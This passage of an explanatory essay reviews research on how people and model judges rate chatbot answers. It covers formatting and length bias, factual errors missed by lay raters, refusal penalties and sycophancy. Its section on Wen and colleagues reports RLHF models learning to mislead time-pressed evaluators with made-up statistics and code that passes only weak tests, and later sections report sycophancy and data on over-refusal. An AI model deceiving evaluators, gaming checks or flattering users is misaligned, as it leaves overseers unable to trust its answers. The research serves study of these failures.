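The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety held up best. Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which makes it nearly independent of total length. Greater variety may reflect richer writing, or just more names and technical terms. Leaving out capitalized words, a rough way to remove names, reduced the estimate only from 16.8% to 13.3%.

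Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43. Overall, the raw and fully adjusted ratings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.93.

Compar:IA's leaderboard applies style control by default, so visitors may not realize how much it affects the rankings. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

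### Is style a bias or part of quality?

GPT-5.3 looks more believable in first place than in 47th, which makes it tempting to conclude that style control uncovers the better models. But that reasoning relies on knowing beforehand which models are better. The style coefficients can't settle the question, because they would be positive even if voters cared only about quality, provided that better answers also tended to have more formatting. Roughly speaking, the regression estimates

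$$\hat\gamma \approx b + a\delta,$$

where $b$ is the effect of the formatting itself, $a$ is how strongly voters respond to quality that the regression doesn't measure, and $\delta$ is how much of that quality typically comes with an extra unit of formatting. Only $b$ can be a bias, and the votes reveal only the sum.

Scale AI's users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after the adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, or that slower answers were better in some way that the adjustment missed.

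Some of the French results suggest that voters reward formatting where it suits the task, which looks more like a preference for quality than a bias. Bold text raised the odds by 39% in requests for advice and 35% in requests for summaries, but the estimate was slightly negative for translations, where bold text has little use. A simple liking for bold text should have had about the same effect in every task. Code blocks helped in programming tasks (+13%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6%). The evidence is only suggestive because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by keyword without validating the method, and the translation estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or positive.

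Readers also have a good reason to like formatting. A 2018 meta-analysis that Zilinskas and colleagues cite covered 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, of headings, emphasis and similar signals in teaching materials. On average, the signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. The participants were learning from a text, not choosing between competing answers, but people who ask chatbots questions often want to learn too.

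If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should match capability benchmarks more closely than the raw one does, but it did not. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven measures that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. The index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the test missed two of the most striking changes in rank.

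This is evidence against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, but only weak evidence that the voters are right. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, measure something quite different from helping with a letter or a recipe. Strong models might also use more formatting for unrelated reasons, in which case adjusting for formatting would lower the correlation even if voters' preference for it were pure bias.

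The best evidence for bias comes from comparing shorter and longer conversations. A standard deviation more bold text raised a chatbot's odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 7% when they voted after two or more. Controlling for length and language as well, the figures were 16% and 3%. The effect of vocabulary variety, which a voter notices only by reading, barely changed (16% and 14%). Perhaps voters rely on how an answer looks when they have little else to go on, and do so less after seeing how each chatbot handles a follow-up question.

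But users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have harder problems or may have received two first answers that were hard to choose between. Allowing the effect of formatting to differ by subject left the pattern almost unchanged, so a different mix of subjects doesn't seem to explain it. Differences in users' patience or purpose could still explain it.

Style is probably partly quality and partly a superficial cue, but nobody has measured how much of each. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems sensible because the raw ranking shows which chatbots people prefer as they are, while the adjusted one estimates a choice users never face, which is what they would prefer if all chatbots wrote at the same length with the same formatting.

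### An experiment that could decide it

An arena could measure the effect of formatting by randomly removing it. Two chatbots would answer as usual, but for half of the voters the site would remove the headings and bold text from one of the answers. The words would be the same for both groups, so any difference in that answer's win rate would have to come from the formatting. Telling a 54% win rate from 50% would take about 5,000 votes (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm), and Compar:IA has collected far more than that. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

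Formatting that helps people read an answer deserves some credit, so votes alone would not show whether the effect was a bias. The experiment would also need to test what readers had understood and include answers known to be wrong. Bold text would be harmful if it won votes for the false claim that Los Angeles is further west than Reno and left readers more convinced of it. But voters would have good reason to like bold text that helped them find the right answer faster.

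Length is harder to test because longer answers usually contain more information. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to lengthen answers without adding information. Voters might reasonably dislike those answers while still preferring longer ones that are more complete.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared markdown and plain-prose versions of answers with the same content. Two people each judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. That is close to the 54% in the French data, but with only 60 judgments the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference.

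### Model judges like formatting even more

Soumik mainly studied language models that act as judges in place of people. On the same 30 pairs, four of the five models he tested preferred markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. On the full set of formatting pairs, he scored each judge by how often it preferred markdown minus how often it preferred plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Asking the judges to reason step by step before choosing lowered Gemini's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

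Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about bold text in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, using a different method. They had six language models judge pairs of answers to a sample of 5,000 Arena prompts, then estimated which features made the models' choices differ from the voters'. All six models gave more credit for bold text than the voters did. They gave less credit than the voters did for creative and engaging writing, perhaps because many people visit Arena to play.

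The evidence on length is mixed. Soumik had a language model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length, with instructions to add detail but no new facts. An unbiased judge should have called these pairs ties. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version 12 points more often, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could detect missing content even though some of them also rewarded padding.

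Results for spoken answers varied similarly. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that human listeners chose the longer of two spoken replies 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter. For three model judges, the gap was 4.1, 14.2 and 17.3 points, so a model judge's length bias can be larger than people's or much smaller.

Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their judges gave less weight to length than Arena's voters did. This is compatible with Soumik's result because the two studies use different baselines. Soumik compared each judge with one that is unaffected by padding, while Maia Polo and colleagues compared each judge with human voters. A judge can therefore favor long answers, but less than the voters do.

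The choice of baseline matters when someone tries to correct a judge. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a language model compare each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its length-controlled version fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then reports the win rate predicted for answers of equal length. Arena's style control is an adaptation of this method. In AlpacaEval, the length difference $\Delta$ enters the regression as

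$$\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)$ is its standard deviation. The function levels off near 1, so a difference of two standard deviations already counts for 96% of the maximum and an extremely long answer has little further effect.

The usual argument for this correction is that model judges give length too much weight, and that removing the effect brings their rankings closer to people's. Maia Polo and colleagues dispute this. They found that GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, also gave length less weight than Arena's voters did. Part of the disagreement is probably over what to measure. The researchers compared individual judgments, while the case for the correction rests on rankings of whole chatbots. A correction could improve those rankings while making individual judgments less like people's. A correction meant to predict human votes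 should leave in as much of the length effect as humans show. Removing all of it might suit someone who wants to measure substance, but it risks also removing credit for completeness.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

A reward model that has learned a slight preference can produce a chatbot that follows it nearly all the time. This is a consequence of the RLHF objective described earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting chatbot. The best possible solution is known exactly:

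$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Take two versions of an answer that differ only in formatting, and suppose that the starting chatbot is equally likely to write either. If people prefer the formatted version with probability $p$, a reward model that reproduces their choices scores it higher by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. After training, the odds of the chatbot writing the formatted version are

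$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises the original odds to the tenth power. Odds of 1.19 to 1 become 5.7 to 1, so a version that 54% of people prefer appears 85% of the time. The table gives results for three values of $\beta$. Its first two rows use preferences like those of the French voters and Soumik's two human judges, and the third uses the lowest rate among his four model judges that preferred markdown.

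| How often the judges prefer the formatted version | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| 57% | 57% | 80% | 94% |
| 73% | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real training usually stops before it reaches this solution, and developers often rescale the rewards, so the figures illustrate the effect and don't predict how any particular chatbot will behave. They show why a majority's taste can crowd out everyone else's. In the first row, 46% of people would have chosen the plain version, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 the chatbot writes it only 15% of the time. The calculation also shows that replacing human raters with a model judge risks exaggerating the preference twice, first in the judge's ratings and again in training.

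Rewarding length can go further wrong than rewarding bold text, because an answer can always be made longer. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's odds of winning a vote by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among answers of above-average length. A reward model that learned from the shorter answers that longer is better, but did not learn that the effect levels off, would keep pushing the chatbot toward lengths its raters never asked for.

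Formatting is also easy to change. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text, and chose not to prompt them to use markdown. Both models ranked low, but adjusting for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. A developer could probably have gained some of those places by adding one line of instructions, without making the model more accurate.

Adjusting a leaderboard for style doesn't change the votes, so a company that trains on them still trains on the voters' taste for style. The company can correct for this by adding the same style terms to the reward model during training and leaving them out when scoring new answers. The reward model then stops rewarding length and bold text for their own sake, but it also stops rewarding them where they help the reader, unless the company has another way to identify those cases.

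## Which factual errors do lay raters miss?

Lay raters often miss factual errors that take effort to check, especially when an answer sounds confident, reads well or cites sources. People with relevant training usually find more of these errors, but miss some too and often disagree about what counts as an error.

### Planted errors and confident answers

Two experiments from 2023 compared the errors crowdworkers noticed with those more careful readers noticed. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the readers' habits have probably changed less.

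For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, some contained deliberate factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 words and about 50 words. One answer with major errors, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute playing and yoga.

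Together, 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged all 5,280 pairs of answers. The 20 experts judged 200 of the pairs. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings that started at 1,000.

| Kind of answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
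| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Several major errors lowered a long answer's Elo rating by 66 points among crowd raters and 270 among experts. At those gaps, the crowd would prefer the correct answer about 59% of the time and the experts about 83%. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, more than the major errors did. The experts penalized short answers about as much as the crowd did, but they penalized major errors more. The experts hardly reacted to one minor error, typically an invented name or a wrong number.

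The crowd might have noticed the errors but cared more about detail. To test this, Wu and Aji asked other raters to judge accuracy alone. The crowd then gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, so most of them apparently hadn't noticed the errors. The experts' ratings are less precise than the crowd's because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but the 270-point gap is probably too large to be chance.

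In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five chatbots hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, and also collected answers without these instructions. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

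| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims, which may be why they had fewer errors.

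The researchers' sample covered five styles, so each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers and could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also knew what the experiment was testing. But a ten-point error in either direction would still leave the crowdworkers far behind the researchers on authoritative answers. Some of the gap must come from haste. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking two answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

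Factual errors also did little to lower an answer's overall score in a study by Hosking and colleagues, where one group marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. The study can't show whether the second group overlooked the factual errors or forgave them. Either way, training a chatbot on such scores only weakly discourages factual errors. It may also reward confidence, since ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

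### Can training make errors harder to spot?

If raters approve some wrong answers, RLHF could teach a chatbot to write more answers like them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing small models before and after training. They measured how often the answers were correct and how often people believed they were.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long reading passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). Most people would need a quarter of an hour to read that much, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part or rely on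 the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

In the other task, programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task, one using a reward model trained on Arena votes and the other using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

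| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judgments of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved an answer | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. On the reading task, where guessing would be wrong half the time, evaluators after RLHF did about as well as guessing with one model and worse with the other.

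The raters seemed to try just as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

The models were more convincing after RLHF. Before it, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students wrote. One of its programs passed all of a student's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, while the earlier model's program for the same problem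 had passed 58% of the benchmark's.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors persuasive.

### A challenge to that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, the reading model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

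The chatbot therefore seldom had the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model had no passage to check the answers against, so it could reward little except persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the reward model trained on Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer chatbot, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original method had left it at about 50%. With the newer chatbot but without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement.

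Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had left the information out deliberately, because human raters in a hurry can't read long documents either. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, since people do rate answers about documents they haven't read, but a poor one for hiding the passage from the chatbot, because a developer who wanted correct answers would supply the text. The original paper also didn't mention the limits.

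The experiment still shows that evaluators with little time approved more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue well for those answers. But it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether their improved model's remaining errors were also harder to spot. They reran only one of the three cases, and they found a milder version of the same problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

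### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations can help readers find errors, but only if they open them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 12,652 votes from a section of Arena where chatbots search the web and cite what they find. They used the style control method, with citation counts in place of formatting.

Answers with one standard deviation more citations than their competitors won about 55% of otherwise even contests (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Users rewarded supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

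This would be expected if voters see that an answer has sources but rarely read them. A chatbot that wrongly placed Los Angeles further west than Reno could gain votes by linking to a page about Los Angeles's beaches. However, these are correlations, and answers with more citations may be more thorough in other ways. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. In some of the cases counted as irrelevant, the page was on a related subject or the chatbot had inferred slightly more than the page supported.

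Three experts judged a sample of 100 pairs to check that users weren't voting at random. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the other 32% as users' mistakes, because the users knew what they wanted and the experts had to guess.

Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse, even though it is a fairly reliable source. When they read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. For example, one user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. An expert who checked only whether the statements were true could have missed these problems.

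### Medical advice

Patients often can't check a medical answer, and a mistake may harm them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran three online experiments with a total of 300 people. They collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

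In one experiment, 96 participants read a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them. The preprint by Shekar and colleagues gives these averages:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

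Participants trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' replies, and the differences could be due to chance. Length can't explain this, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Clarity probably helped the AI answers, since participants found even the less accurate ones easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were hastily typed and full of misspellings.

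Some of the AI responses labelled "low accuracy" may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a response was accurate, and three "maybes" with one "yes" were enough to put it in the low group. They also knew that an AI had written the responses. When six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas graders who knew the source marked the AI down. The gap between the public and the experts could therefore come partly from the experts' prejudice against AI.

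More recent studies often find that patients like AI answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), which used questions from patients about weight-loss surgery, 64.9% of participants preferred the AI's answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians'. Participants also rated the AI's answers as more complete. This doesn't by itself show that they missed errors, and patients may be right to prefer a fuller answer. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, reports that clinicians who checked AI answers generally found no major harmful errors, though they did find occasional inaccuracies.

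People are much more skeptical of advice when they know it comes from an AI. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* (2026), a survey at one clinic, patients gave a median confidence rating of 5 to doctors' recommendations, 2 to language models' recommendations, and 5 to recommendations doctors made with a language model's help. Shekar and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's, but the label did not significantly raise trust in less accurate answers. Patients who say they distrust medical AI may still prefer its answers in a blind comparison like those on an arena.

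### Specialists miss errors too

Specialists can agree on which answer is better without agreeing on which answers contain mistakes. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), three evaluators, described as beginner, advanced and expert, compared physicians' and a chatbot's advice about medicines in 70 cases. All three preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases, but they disagreed about which answers contained errors.

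| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with a factual error | Physicians' answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 46% | 6% |
| Advanced | 33% | 7% |
| Expert | 56% | 17% |

The evaluators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa), was 0.94 on which answer they preferred but only 0.49 on whether an answer contained an error. The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more in the chatbot's answers than the advanced evaluator did. Each level had only one evaluator, so these differences may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

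Specialists' overall preferences can also conflict with their own detailed assessments. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* describes MOOVE, a platform on which 736 clinicians made 18,685 blind comparisons between answers from 13 medical language models. The clinicians also scored answers on a rubric from −2 to +2, with negative scores for unsafe, misleading or inadequate content. Models that the clinicians often preferred could score poorly on safety.

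One explanation is that clinicians also enjoy fluent writing. Ghassemi, a researcher quoted in a 2026 news article by the medical publisher JMIR, argues that physicians' overall rankings favor the leading general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. If so, a company that wants to find medical errors should ask physicians to look for them rather than ask which answer they like. Asking Wu and Aji's crowd a separate question about accuracy didn't help much, but physicians are more likely to have the knowledge to answer it.

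Expertise is also narrow. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. Three members of the team reviewed 150 votes from the site's wider community. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

### Do specialists rank chatbots differently?

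SciArena gives some idea of how an arena changes when its voters know the field. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site finds relevant papers for each question, and two models use the same papers to write answers with citations. By January 2026 it had 20,832 votes. When two researchers from closely related fields judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 82% of the time.

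Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of length and citations much as Miroyan and colleagues did, and the table compares the two sets of coefficients.

| Feature of an answer | General users (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradictory ones) |
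| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers penalized bad citations, whereas the general users rewarded irrelevant ones almost as much as good ones. This is probably the clearest sign that people who know a field vote differently, but some of the contrast may come from other differences between the two sites. SciArena's questions are about the literature itself, so whether a paper supports a claim is often the point of the question. The site also removes markdown and gives both models in each pair the same set of papers.

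The same problem affects the ranking. OpenAI's o3 led SciArena in January 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes that involved o3, mostly on engineering, and noted that it explained the cited papers in more detail and used more precise terminology. But o3 also tends to write in plain text, which had lowered its rank on Scale AI's leaderboard but didn't hurt it on SciArena, where every answer is in plain text. o3 would have gained from that format even if the two leaderboards had had the same voters.

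Small samples make finer comparisons unreliable. GPT-5.1's rating on SciArena was 1161 in the natural sciences and 996 in the humanities and social sciences, but the model had only 200 votes in total, or about 50 for each of the four broad fields. With so few votes, a rating can easily be off by 100 points.

*MedArena*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), has the same difficulty. It lets clinicians compare answers to their own medical questions, and in 2025 HAI reported more than 1,200 preferences from over 300 clinicians on 11 models. That is about 220 comparisons per model, enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but not to separate close competitors.

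A better test has lay people and experts judge the same answers. In Wu and Aji's study, as in Jha's, the two groups produced similar rankings. The rank correlation across Wu and Aji's twelve kinds of answer, calculated from their ratings, was 0.83. The largest disagreement was over long answers with several major errors, which lay people ranked 5th and experts ranked 9th. Who votes is therefore likely to matter most for the rank of a chatbot that makes serious mistakes in long, fluent answers.

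## Do users approve of answers that are unsafe or bad for them?

Users quite often approve of answers that are unsafe or bad for them. Arena voters tend to vote against a chatbot that turns down a request, even when the request is harmful, and people give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. Many of these users can see what the answer contains and like it, and they may not be missing a factual error, which makes it harder to say that their judgment is wrong.

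### What wins votes

Style control measures only features someone has thought to count. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to discover features from the data.

Movva and colleagues converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from a short list of features. They allowed 32 features per dataset and an average of four per pair. Because the network can use so few features at a time, each one tends to correspond to something a person would recognize, such as emoji or refusals.

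The features start out as unlabeled numbers. GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the two answers differed. A smaller model then applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the team kept only the descriptions that matched the numbers better than chance. Finally, a regression estimated which features win votes:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell).$$

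Here $z$ measures how much more of the feature there is in answer A than in answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. A positive $\beta$ means that when two answers are equally long, the one with more of the feature tends to win.

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they explain much, but not all, of what can be predicted about people's choices. The table shows some of the results.

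| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Arena | Uses markdown formatting | +19 points | 45% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
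| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 points | 4% |

Refusing had the largest effect in the Arena data, where users tended to vote against it. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, annotators tended to prefer answers that refused violent or illegal requests. The annotators were not safety specialists, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that they were working on a project that valued harmlessness, while Arena users bring their own requests and vote as they please.

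Developers often combine such datasets for training. A reward model trained on both would get opposite training signals about refusals, and the standard method cannot represent the disagreement.

### Which refusals do voters punish?

Chatbots refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and voters have good reason to punish that, so the Arena result doesn't necessarily show that voters want harmful content. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score more than any other fault. In the PRISM study, researchers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects. Participants disliked answers that wouldn't engage and preferred a neutral tone to partisan language, so they seem to have wanted a balanced discussion.

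Movva and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that needless refusals can't explain the whole Arena result. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, chatbots correctly refused toxic requests while their opponents often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. The preference for sexual content also did not change when the team removed every pair in which either chatbot had explicitly refused, so a dislike of refusals can't explain that preference.

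Neither result shows how many of the 31 points come from votes for harmful content. The examples with the strongest refusals may not be typical of the rest. The feature appears in 16% of pairs, but only 8.8% contain an explicit refusal, so much of what it measures is probably milder, such as evasive answers. Sexual roleplay is also a poor test of whether voters want harm, because an adult who asks a chatbot for an erotic story may be breaking a company's rules without hurting anyone.

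To separate the two kinds of vote, researchers would need to label each refused prompt as harmful or harmless and estimate the penalty for refusing each kind. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how people react to refusals, comes closer to this. It varied the user's intent and the chatbot's type of response, and measured how ethically appropriate people found the response. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in their judgments, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. If people objected only to needless refusals, intent should have mattered much more.

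People may even prefer an invented answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (answers the chatbot made up), and least satisfied with refusals. This would make sense if they couldn't always recognize hallucinations, which can look helpful.

Explaining a refusal makes it less unpopular. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, though people who met no refusals were still slightly more satisfied with their answers overall. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several user studies in which people preferred refusals that gave reasons and suggested alternatives. Some of the penalty for refusals on Arena may therefore be for curtness, which a developer could fix without making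 the chatbot comply with more requests.

### What a reward model learns from these votes

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%. Scores on the other sections, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

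The 8.9% score doesn't prove that voters wanted harmful answers. A reward model that had learned to penalize every refusal would also do worse than guessing wherever refusing was right, even if it had learned this from votes against needless refusals. Votes that are each reasonable can therefore make a chatbot less safe. Relabeling has the opposite risk, because reversing a justified vote against a needless refusal would teach the reward model to favor such refusals. Limiting relabeling to the strongest examples reduces that risk. Even after relabeling, the reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

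The same votes also affect public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with those votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The recalculation assumes that safety testers are right wherever their preferences conflict with the voters', so the adjusted ranking measures something different from the original.

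### Taking the user's side

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether chatbots agreed with mistaken claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that chatbots tended to give answers people would rate highly instead of accurate ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that this work gave some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but that it was unclear how much comes from pretraining.

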